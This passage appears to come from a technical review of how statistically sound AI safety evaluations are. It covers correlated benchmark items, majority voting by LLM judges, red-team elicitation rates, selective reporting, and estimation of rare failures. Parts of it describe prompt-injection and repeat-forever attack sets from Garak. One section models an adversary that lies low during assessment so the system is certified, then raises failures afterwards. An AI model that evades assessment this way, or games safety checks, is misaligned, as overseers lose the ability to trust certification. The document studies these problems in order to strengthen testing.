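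*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher ρ than the one for GSM-Symbolic. Its benchmark tests whether models can recommend the right repair when a sensor on industrial equipment sets off an alarm. Of its questions, 5,180 come from only 118 expert-written rules, or about 44 per rule. The mean ρ across 30 models is 0.896, which gives an effective sample size of about 130. By the design effect formula, this makes the confidence intervals about six times wider than if the questions were independent.

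However, that ρ seems too high. When De Silva and colleagues treat each rule as one observation, the intervals are only 3.2 times wider, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500. The scores also fit the lower value better. If ρ were 0.9 and scores followed a beta-binomial distribution, a model would get all or none of the questions right on about 80 percent of the rules. This happened for only 7.3 percent of the combinations of rule and model. The reported figure may instead describe how reliably a rule's average score over 44 questions distinguishes it from other rules. That reliability would be about 0.9 even if the correlation between two questions on the same rule were only 0.2.

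Even the lower value affects comparisons between models. If the two leading models were equally good, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance 15 percent of the time under a test that treats the questions as independent, and 51 percent of the time under one that compares the models rule by rule.

### Attack prompts

Safety tests may have the same problem, because attack prompts are often variations on one known weakness. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) studied four sets of 36 to 64 prompts from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. One set hides an instruction in a text to be translated, and another asks the model to repeat a word forever, to see whether it starts producing other text. They ran each prompt 25 times on two small, older models.

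The method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups prompts whose numbers are similar. It lets the number of groups vary and gives more weight to groupings that fit the observed outcomes. Each group has a single success rate, and the overall rate is the average over groups, so a group of twenty near-copies counts no more than a group of one. There were 1.3 to 5.6 times as many prompts as groups. If the 520 prompts in the running example overlapped to the same degree, they would be equivalent to between 93 and 400 independent prompts.

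Grouping can also change which model looks safer. In the set that tries to make a model output terminal control codes, attacks succeeded 31 percent of the time on one model and 21 percent on the other. After grouping, the estimates were 26 and 24 percent.

For the first of those models, the corrected interval (24 to 28 percent) was narrower than the ordinary one (22 to 40 percent), although allowing for dependence normally widens an interval. The corrected interval describes uncertainty about the groups in the test, which running each prompt 25 times greatly reduces. It leaves out uncertainty about groups outside the test, and a general safety claim covers those groups too. The study also doesn't show how strongly rare failures cluster, because the attacks in these four sets succeeded between 4 and 70 percent of the time.

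### One judge asked ten times

Dependence also affects scoring. When a language model judges answers, developers often ask it for several verdicts on each one and take the majority. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how much the extra verdicts add. Seven models judged whether each of 250 answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model gave ten verdicts per answer under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500.

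On the part of the data with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ρ between verdicts on the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Collecting more verdicts hardly helps, because the effective number of independent verdicts cannot exceed 1/ρ. For the judge with the lowest ρ under the standard prompt, doubling the verdicts from ten to twenty would raise the effective number from 1.81 to 1.89, and the limit is 1.99. On the harder part of the data, the limit was higher in some cases but never above 3.13. Larger judges were no better in this respect than smaller ones.

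Zhang and Martinez also simulated how dependence between verdicts affects majority voting. With independent verdicts, a single verdict was right about 86 percent of the time and the majority of ten was right 99.6 percent of the time. With a ρ of 0.9, both were right 86.5 percent of the time.

A judge's consistency can also make it look more accurate than it is. When researchers have no human labels, they sometimes estimate a judge's error rates from how often its verdicts on the same item differ. The standard version of this method assumes that the verdicts are independent given the true label. It underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and data that Zhang and Martinez tried. A safety judge that always misreads a certain style of harmful answer as a refusal would look highly reliable by this method.

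### Panels of judges

A developer might instead use several judges from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model classified the first sentence as implying the second, contradicting it or doing neither. For each pair, 100 people had given an answer, and Kohli treated the most common one as correct.

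The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent.

Unanimous agreement among the nine judges was also weaker evidence than it looks. They all agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those, whereas they would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. The share of all pairs on which every judge errs may matter more for safety scoring, because a developer can send an answer for human review if even one judge flags it. That share was 5.1 percent. Between two and three independent judges with the same average error rate, 32.5 percent, would all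 err about that often, so "two effective votes" is a reasonable guide here too.

People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these errors may be reasonable minority views. But on the pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent judges. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses when the correct choice was already known, it was worth 1.99. Kohli estimates that human panels on the sentence tasks were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. That estimate uses human labels drawn at random from the pool for each pair, so it doesn't account for any habits that particular annotators share.

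Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The judges' errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it to 1.94.

### Wrong answers in common

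Larger groups of models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 2,485 pairs of models on questions from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than others, and more accurate models shared wrong answers more often than less accurate ones.

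The pattern is stronger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, so on about 14 percent of the questions the vote failed to select a correct answer that at least one model had given.

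Agreement on a wrong answer doesn't prove that two models share a fault, because some wrong options are likely to mislead almost any model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with the rate at which other models that get the question wrong choose the same answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions and similar training data as possible reasons why GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. That comparison used only 46 questions, so the overlap could have been chance.

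Voting fails in each of these cases. The developer can fix a faulty question, but if the models learned the same misconception from similar data, a tenth model will probably have it too.

### Separately written programs

Software engineers hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently, as computer scientists now hope the models on a panel will. *N-version programming*, in which such versions vote on each output, assumes this independence.

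John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked the outputs against a reference program.

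Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 130 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed. Different programmers had sometimes made the same mistake, and sometimes different mistakes that affected the same inputs.

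Voting still reduced failures by a factor of 19. A single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a majority of three versions failed on about 37. If failures had been independent, the factor would have been more than 600.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his colleagues disputed the experiment's relevance. They objected that the programmers were students, that the problem was small, and that the experiment left out safeguards their method required against related mistakes. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had rejected only the assumption of independence, and only for this program. They had not claimed that voting was useless.

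The objections are good reasons not to apply the factor of 19 to professional software. They are weaker as a defence of independence, because there is a general reason to expect versions to fail together. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained it in 1985. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. If two teams work without any contact, the probability that both versions fail on a random input is

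(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so versions written by separate teams will then fail together more often than independence predicts. The same formula applies to judges if some answers are harder to judge. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that versions can, in principle, fail together less often than independent ones would if the teams use deliberately different methods and the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

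### Using these values in a safety test

Suppose again that the 520 refusals came from 52 templates with ten wordings each, and that the developer takes ρ from one of the capability benchmarks. The last two columns use the beta-binomial model.

| Source of the value | ρ | Effective sample size | Chance that a model failing 1 percent of the time gets a clean result | Likelihood ratio for "never fails" against 1 percent |
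|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the same repository (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.04 | 382 | 1.2 percent | 85 |
| Questions from the same rule (DiagnosticIQ, lower value) | 0.2 | 186 | 6 percent | 17 |
| Variants of the same template (GSM-Symbolic) | 0.74 | 68 | 38 percent | 2.6 |

The same clean result can therefore be strong or very weak evidence, depending on which value the developer borrows. For rewordings of one template, GSM-Symbolic has the most similar structure. But it measures whether a small model can solve problems, and it is unclear whether a large model's refusals cluster in the same way.

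The value of ρ also depends on what counts as a failure. When Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the estimate fell from 0.74 to 0.28 and ranged from 0 to 0.61 depending on which problems were used. Intervals that Qiu had widened to allow for clustering then contained the true score as little as 76 percent of the time, instead of the intended 95 percent. Testers face the same difficulty if they count a prompt as failed when any of several responses is harmful.

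ρ can also differ between models on the same test. On SWE-bench Verified, it ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for most systems. Even so, Qiu could usually use the results of ten randomly chosen systems to predict, to within about 3 percent, how much the typical remaining system's score would vary if its tasks came from only a few repositories. A safety tester could similarly try to estimate ρ from earlier models that failed some of the same prompts. This would work only if the new model's failures cluster as the earlier models' failures did, which is doubtful if the developer has since trained the new model on the templates where its predecessors failed.

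A tester can also mistake a difference between categories for dependence. Qiu grouped the problems in MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, by subject and level, and the design effect formula seemed to fit well. But the extra variation came from changes in the mix of categories between draws, and it disappeared when Qiu kept the mix fixed. If a safety claim covers a fixed mix of harms and the test always uses that mix, the tester should look for correlation *within* each kind of harm.

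A developer using several judges needs to know how strongly their failures to notice harmful answers are correlated. None of these studies measured that correlation. It could matter even more than Kohli's results suggest, because dependence multiplies the rate of shared errors by more when errors are rare. Suppose two judges each miss 1 percent of harmful answers. If they err independently, both miss the same answer once in 10,000 harmful answers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, both miss it about once in 250.

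## Test cases chosen by hand or by attack

Even if the 520 prompts in the running example were independent, the clean result would put an upper bound on the failure rate only for requests drawn in the same way. People who build safety tests rarely draw prompts from real use. They write them by hand, generate them from templates, or look for attacks that work. Averaging a benchmark's scores treats its prompts as a random sample of some real use, but they generally aren't one (Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024, *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*).

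### A change in the mix of requests

Suppose a model gives dangerous help whenever a request is in a certain language, and never otherwise. Requests in this language make up 0.1 percent of the pool from which the developer draws test prompts, but 5 percent of the dangerous requests that users send. A test of 520 prompts has a 59 percent chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of including none in that language. If that happens, the developer sees no failures and reports that the failure rate is below 0.57 percent. This is true of the pool, but in use the model fails on 5 percent of dangerous requests, nearly nine times the reported limit.

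A larger test may not help. If one in a million prompts in the pool were in the language, a test of 10,000 prompts would miss it 99 percent of the time, and the result would place no limit on how many users write in it. Kaur showed that, for this reason, no number of passes limits the failure rate in use unless the developer assumes something about how the test relates to use.

### Assumptions that link the test to use

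One such assumption is a limit on how much more common any request is in use than in the test. If no request is more than 50 times as common in use, the same limit applies to the failing requests as a group, so the failure rate in use is at most 50 times the rate in the test. The bound of 0.57 percent then becomes about 29 percent. This bound is correct in the example, where the ratio is exactly 50 and the real rate is 5 percent, but it is too high to support a safety claim. To get the bound in use below 1 percent, the developer would need about 15,000 trials without a failure.

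A different assumption gives a better bound here. Suppose the developer knows that replacing 5 percent of the test pool would be enough to make it match the mix of cases found in use. The replacements can add at most 5 percentage points to the failure rate, so the bound is about 5.6 percent. The developer can't confirm either assumption from the test results and has to know something about users.

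Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, bound the failure rate of systems that shut down nuclear reactors. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of incident, with only six tests of the rarest kind. If incidents occur in the same proportions as in the test, the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But if the proportions could be wrong by ten percentage points, the rarest kind might make up 10.2 percent of incidents instead of 0.2 percent. That is 51 times as many, and the bound rises to 5.1 percent. An exact calculation uses the six passes, which show that the failure rate for the rarest kind is below 39 percent, and multiplies this limit by 10.2 percent to give a bound of 4.0 percent.

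Running another 300 tests of the rare kind, which increases the total by only a tenth, lowers the worst case to about 0.23 percent. With 300 extra tests of each kind, the original bound of 0.1 percent holds however the proportions shift within the ten points.

A developer who knows nothing about the mix of requests can plan for the worst case, in which every user sends the kind that the model handles worst. If the 520 prompts consisted of 20 requests of each of 26 kinds, a clean result would give a worst-case bound of 14 percent. A bound of 1 percent would take 299 clean trials of each kind, or 7,774 in all. Testing kind by kind, called *stratified sampling*, doesn't require knowing how common each kind is. It still assumes that the list of kinds is complete and that the tested requests of each kind resemble the ones users send.

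If the developer does know how common each kind is, they can reweight the results. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that is right about 95 percent of the time on cats and 85 percent on dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs would report 94 percent accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs would report 86 percent. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so the classifier would be right on 90.7 percent of photographs taken there. Either tester could have got this figure by weighting their cat and dog accuracies 4 to 3.

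Reweighting reduces precision. The first tester's reweighted figure depends heavily on only 100 dogs, so it is about as precise as one from a representative test a third the size. When a test finds no failures, reweighting changes only the upper bound on the failure rate. The observed rate stays at zero because rates that are all zero average to zero under any weights.

Reliable figures for how often each kind of request occurs may not exist. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, note that a new product has no record of use, that use changes over time, and that different people use the same software differently. An attacker who finds a request that works will also probably send it again and may tell others, which shifts the mix of requests towards those the model gets wrong.

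### The distance between benchmarks and real requests

Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with real user queries, measuring similarity in wording and in meaning, as a neural network represents it. By either measure, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. As whole collections, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur concludes that testers can't combine the two benchmarks to locate real use somewhere between them.

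These distances are hard to turn into a limit on failures because they are averages over many prompts. In the language example, the test and actual use differ in only about 5 percent of requests, but their failure rates differ fiftyfold. The distances also give no information about attackers, since a benchmark can be far from ordinary conversations and still close to what attackers send. Kaur therefore thinks collecting real attacks is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

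### What a failed attack is worth

A test doesn't have to resemble ordinary use to be informative. A tester can instead look for cases on which safe and unsafe models behave differently. Let q₁ be the probability that a procedure, such as a red-team campaign, gets harmful output from an unsafe model, and let q₀ be the probability that it gets such output from an acceptably safe one. Kaur calls these *elicitation rates*. If the procedure fails, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is

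(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)

Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. The rates below are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements:

| Procedure | q₁ | q₀ | Ratio for "safe" if it fails once | Bits | Ratio for "unsafe" if it succeeds once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign that separates safe from unsafe models | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 3.17 | 9 |
| Campaign that works on nearly every model | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 1.06 |
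| One benchmark prompt | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1.0005 | 0.0007 | 2 |

Both campaigns break 90 percent of unsafe models, but the second often breaks acceptable models too, perhaps because its judge counts borderline answers as harmful. If the first campaign fails once to break a model, that is therefore stronger evidence that the model is acceptable than five independent failures of the second, which multiply the odds by only 7.6. Red-team reports usually give the attack success rate, which would look just as impressive for the second campaign as for the first.

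About 4,400 benchmark prompts of the kind in the last row would provide as much evidence as one failure of the first campaign. Three such failures would multiply the odds by 729, whereas multiplying them by 100 took 9,204 passes at a rival failure rate of 0.1 percent. This is the main argument for using skilled attacks rather than bigger benchmarks, but it depends on the values of q₁ and q₀.

To estimate q₁, a tester needs a positive control, which here is a model known to have the dangerous capability. The tester runs the whole procedure on this model several times and counts the successes. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them, and without that figure nobody can tell how much evidence a failed attack provides.

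The control needs more than a few runs. If the procedure succeeds in all ten runs, q₁ could still be as low as 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence. One failed campaign would then have a likelihood ratio of only 3.9 in favor of safety, even if the procedure never succeeds against a safe model. The control must also resemble the model under test. A fault that a developer deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and the measured q₁ would then be too high.

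Measuring q₀ is even harder, because the tester needs a model that really is acceptably safe. If the tester knows only an upper limit on q₀, using that limit in the formula gives a cautious estimate of how much the failed attack supports the safety claim.

Both rates describe a whole campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. The 90 percent chance of breaking an unsafe model already includes the effect of all hundred probes. Counting each probe as a trial at the same rates would raise the likelihood ratio from 9 to 9¹⁰⁰. Giving each probe a lower rate wouldn't solve the problem, because the probes share an expert, a strategy and often a conversation. If the first twenty fail, the rest are more likely to fail too. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over.

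Even complete restarts may not be independent. Suppose safe models never give in, and q₁ is 0.9 because a team's methods always work on nine unsafe models in ten and never on the tenth. Five failed campaigns by that team then have a likelihood ratio of 10, the same as one failed campaign, whereas five independent failures would have a ratio of 100,000. The developer would learn more from a second team with different methods.

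### Random and partition testing

Software engineers have argued since the 1970s about whether to choose test cases or draw them at random. In *partition testing*, the tester divides the possible inputs into classes and tries at least one from each. In *random testing*, the tester draws from all possible inputs. Chen and colleagues trace the dispute to two textbooks, one from 1978 that recommended random testing for the final test of a program and one from 1979 that called it probably the poorest method.

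In 1984 Duran and Ntafos published simulations comparing random testing with partition testing, which divides the possible inputs into classes and tests each class. The choice of method made surprisingly little difference, and 32 random tests were about as good at finding a failure as 25 tests from separate classes. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, varied the simulations and got similar results. Partition testing had a clear advantage only if testers already suspected where the failures were and gave those places their own classes. Hamlet and Taylor therefore proposed *suspicion testing*, which concentrates on code by the least experienced programmer, code that has failed before, and code that makes a designer uneasy.

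Hamlet and Taylor distinguish between looking for failures and gaining confidence. Strange inputs are good for finding failures, but passing them doesn't show how often a program will fail in daily use. By their figures, a tester needs about 4.6 million passes on inputs drawn from real use to be 99 percent confident that a program fails less than once in a million runs. One pass in each of 100 classes of input shows only that it fails less than about 1 time in 25. The gap comes mostly from the number of tests, since 100 random passes would give much the same limit. Hamlet and Taylor argue that choosing classes cleverly can't make up for so large a difference in numbers.

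*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares testing methods by how reliable a program is after developers fix every fault the tests find. In one example, a program has a large fault that causes failure in 1 percent of uses and five small faults that each cause failure in 0.1 percent. The developers want a total failure rate of 1 percent or less, so they must find either the large fault or all five small ones. They can run six tests, either drawn at random from real use or aimed one at each fault. The test aimed at the large fault has only a 1 percent chance of finding it.

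| How the testers choose the six tests | Chance of finding at least one fault | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| At random from real use | 8.7 percent | 5.8 percent |
| Aimed, and certain to find each small fault | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Aimed, with a 70 percent chance of finding each small fault | 99.8 percent | 17.6 percent |
| Aimed, with a 50 percent chance of finding each small fault | 96.9 percent | 4.1 percent |
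| Aimed, certain to find four small faults, with a 1 percent chance of finding the fifth | 100 percent | 2.0 percent |

An aimed test has a 50 percent chance of finding the small fault it targets, 500 times the chance of a random test. The testers almost always find something, but they reach the reliability target less often than if they had drawn tests at random. On average they still leave the program slightly more reliable, with a failure rate of 1.24 percent instead of 1.44 percent. Frankl and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but it shows that a red team can find many faults without the model becoming much safer for its users.

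Their measure treats all failures as equally bad, but they aren't if one of the small faults could help somebody start an epidemic. Hamlet and Taylor regard partition testing as the only way to address catastrophic failures too rare to appear in random tests. But Frankl and colleagues conclude that chosen tests can't demonstrate how reliable a program has become, even when they make it more reliable. Bernot, Bouaziz and Legall (1997) similarly hold that passes on hand-picked cases deserve as much confidence as the criteria for picking them, whereas random draws give a numerical measure of confidence. Measured elicitation rates would also give a number for chosen tests, but it would describe how likely the model is to have a fault, not how often users will encounter it.

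Testers can also combine the two methods by giving each class a number of tests proportional to its size. Chen and colleagues report a proof that, if the classes don't overlap and the tests are independent, this is never worse than random testing at finding at least one failure, wherever the failures are. The gain is tiny when failures are rare. If a model fails on 1 percent of inputs, all in one half of the input space, 520 random tests have a 0.54 percent chance of missing every failure, and 260 tests from each half have a 0.52 percent chance.

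### Stopping rules and selective reporting

Testers also choose when to stop. Extending a test after the model fails it gives the model another chance to pass. If the tester can extend the test without limit, a model whose failure rate is exactly at the threshold is certain to pass eventually, because the observed rate keeps moving above and below the true rate.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, preprint, October 2026) gives a rule that avoids this problem. It works like the sequential probability ratio test but has only the upper limit, at which the tester certifies the system. If the claimed rate is 0.1 percent and the rival rate is 1 percent, a system that fails at the rival rate or above has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching a ratio of 20, however long the tester continues. The trials need not be independent, provided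 that each has at least a 1 percent chance of failure whatever happened before it. Because the rule lets the tester stop at any time, it requires 332 passes in a row instead of 299.

No stopping rule helps if the tester hides some of the results. Suppose a developer tests a model on a suite of 299 prompts and, if it fails any of them, discards the suite and tries another, up to ten in total. The developer reports only the clean suite. A model that fails 1 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of producing such a report, so the report favours "never fails" over a 1 percent failure rate by a likelihood ratio of only 2.5. A clean result on a single suite chosen in advance would have a ratio of 20. Every discarded suite contains a failure, so readers who knew about one would know that "never fails" was false.

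Developers can similarly weaken the evidence, without hiding anything, by training a model on the prompts it failed and then rerunning those prompts. Hamlet and Taylor warn that once programmers have fixed the faults a test was designed to find, there is no reason to think the test has any further significance. Yet they say the final test before release is always of this kind, because developers release software when they stop finding failures. Bishop and Povyakalo describe a stricter practice for nuclear protection systems, in which engineers must correct the software and restart testing from scratch after a single failure. For a language model, restarting from scratch would also require new prompts.

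Kaur proposes that developers register the harms, the failure rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the release criteria before making any release decision. Independent bodies would keep some prompts secret so nobody could train on them. Developers would also report both elicitation rates, name the positive control, and say how much more often unfamiliar types of attack succeed than known ones.

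### An adversary who waits

An adversary who knows when testing ends can wait until then to attack. Singh considers one who has continuing access to an AI system and could make it fail more often, but does nothing during the assessment. The assessor then sees exactly what an untouched system would produce, so no statistical test can tell the two systems apart, and the assessor will certify both equally often.

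The statistical guarantee behind the certificate is still correct. It limits the chance of certifying a system whose failure rate is high throughout the assessment. It gives no probability that the system is safe, and it doesn't cover a change that happens later. Singh calculates how much harm this leaves possible. Let 1 − γ be the lowest probability with which the assessor certifies an untouched system, and suppose that the adversary can raise the failure rate from p to v during H later uses that nobody inspects. The expected number of extra failures is then at least

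H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

If the adversary can raise the failure rate from 0.1 to 10 percent, and the assessor certifies 95 percent of untouched systems, the adversary can cause an average of about 940 extra failures over 10,000 uses. A longer or stricter test lowers this number only if it also certifies fewer untouched systems. A cap on how much more common each case can be in use than in the test doesn't help either, because cases in which the adversary interferes never occur in the test.

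The result assumes that the adversary can imitate an untouched system perfectly, learns when the assessor has issued the certificate, and keeps access afterwards. It also assumes that the assessor never withdraws the certificate. The result therefore doesn't apply if the developer cuts off the adversary's access, or monitors the system in use and shuts it down if failures become too frequent. Singh proves that with a suitable monitor, the number of failures above a chosen reference rate grows only roughly as the square root of the number of uses, even if the adversary can see the monitor's readings. This guarantee requires trustworthy records of what the system did and a permanent shutdown after an alarm, which can't undo earlier harm.

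## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A test of 520 prompts can't distinguish a model that fails once in 100,000 requests from one that fails once in a billion, because both will almost certainly pass every trial. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to estimate such rates from small tests and then checked the estimates against counts from much larger tests. Each method uses an assumption in place of the missing observations, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on whether that assumption holds.

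### Sampling where failures are common

In *importance sampling*, the tester includes inputs that are likely to cause failures more often than they occur in use, then adjusts the estimate to correct for this. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is in a language in which the model gives dangerous help half the time, and the overall failure rate is 5 in a million. A tester drawing requests at random would need about 200,000 to see one failure. With importance sampling, the tester draws 1,000 requests, half of them in that language, and sees about 250 failures. Requests in the language are 50,000 times as common in this test as in use, so each failure counts as 1/50,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is (250/50,000)/1,000, or 5 in a million.

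In general, if an input x has probability p(x) in use and q(x) in the test, the estimate from n trials is

(1/n) × [sum of p(x)/q(x) over the trials that failed]

This estimate is correct on average for any q that gives every failing input some chance of being drawn. But a tester who never thinks of the language will nearly always get zero.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested the method on language models with only one, two and four layers. A "failure" meant that the model chose one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. The inputs were strings of random tokens of eight types, such as Python code and Spanish text. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each type through each model and picked 256 target tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They then allowed each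 estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. A token with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the lowest rates they used as true values are rough.

Two methods searched for failing inputs using the model's gradients, which show how changing an input token would change the target token's score. The first made tokens that raise this score more common, treating each position separately. The second changed one token at a time in a random walk towards high-scoring inputs, so it could also find combinations of tokens that work together. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

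Wu and Hilton also tested *activation extrapolation*, which estimates the probability of failure without searching for failing inputs. Their main version records the model's internal activity on random inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and joins every first part to every second part. About 65,000 records give more than 4 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

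Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two methods, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton still think methods that don't search for failures are worth developing, because some failures are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. No feasible search would find an input with a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate if one treats the outputs as random.

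### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how close each query comes to causing a failure. A model that refuses a query 999 times may comply on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful response the query's *elicitation probability*. (Kaur's elicitation rates describe a whole attack campaign, not one query.)

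Suppose a developer measures this probability for 1,000 queries and finds the pattern in the first three rows:

| Share of queries at least this dangerous | Chance that one response is harmful | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻², or 1 in 100 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻¹, or 1 in 10 | forecast |
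| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁰·⁵, or about 1 in 3 | forecast |

The exponent halves each time the queries become ten times rarer. A developer who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see no failures. But if the pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 queries will get a harmful response about a third of the time.

Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a regular pattern. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values follow one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel shape. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the small sample and extend it to higher scores.

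To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances and computed how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

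A single sentence is a narrow definition of harm. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword that indicated harm. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

All of this assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, that attackers don't adapt, and that the ten worst queries in the sample follow the same pattern as the worst ones in use. Suppose 1 query in 50,000 uses a certain cipher, and the model always complies with those queries. A sample of 1,000 has a 98 percent chance of containing none of them, in which case the line through its ten highest scores would carry no information about the cipher.

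### Scoring an estimate that may be zero

Checking a method against a large count also requires deciding which errors are worse. Suppose the true rate is 1 in a million, and one method gives 1 in 10 million while another gives 1 in 100,000. Squared error makes the overestimate 100 times as bad as the underestimate, while on a logarithmic scale they are equally bad. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true rate divided by the estimate. This loss makes the underestimate about 4.8 times as bad as the overestimate.

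By that measure an estimate of zero is infinitely bad, and importance sampling gives zero whenever the search finds no failing input. Wu and Hilton avoided the problem by fitting a correction to each method's estimates, but this required the true rates, which a developer wouldn't have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite at zero. For a true rate q and an estimate p, it is

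∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets the relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates. At α = 1.5, errors by the same factor in either direction are penalised about equally, and a higher α penalises underestimates more heavily. The loss is also *proper*, which means that reporting one's best estimate gives the best expected score.

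Parulekar and Liu also tested a new estimation method on Wu and Hilton's models. It uses *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester starts with many records of the model's internal activity, keeps those closest to producing the target, replaces the rest with altered copies of the ones kept, and repeats. If the tester keeps half the records each round and reaches the target after twenty rounds, the estimate is (1/2)²⁰, or about 1 in a million. The altered copies have to resemble activity that real inputs would cause, so the method relies on a fitted distribution of that activity.

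At α = 1.5, the new method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. At α = 2, Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer could therefore make either method look better by choosing α after seeing the scores. For a catastrophic harm, an overestimate is usually a less serious mistake than an underestimate, but the developer should state that preference before seeing the scores.

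### Failures that share a cause

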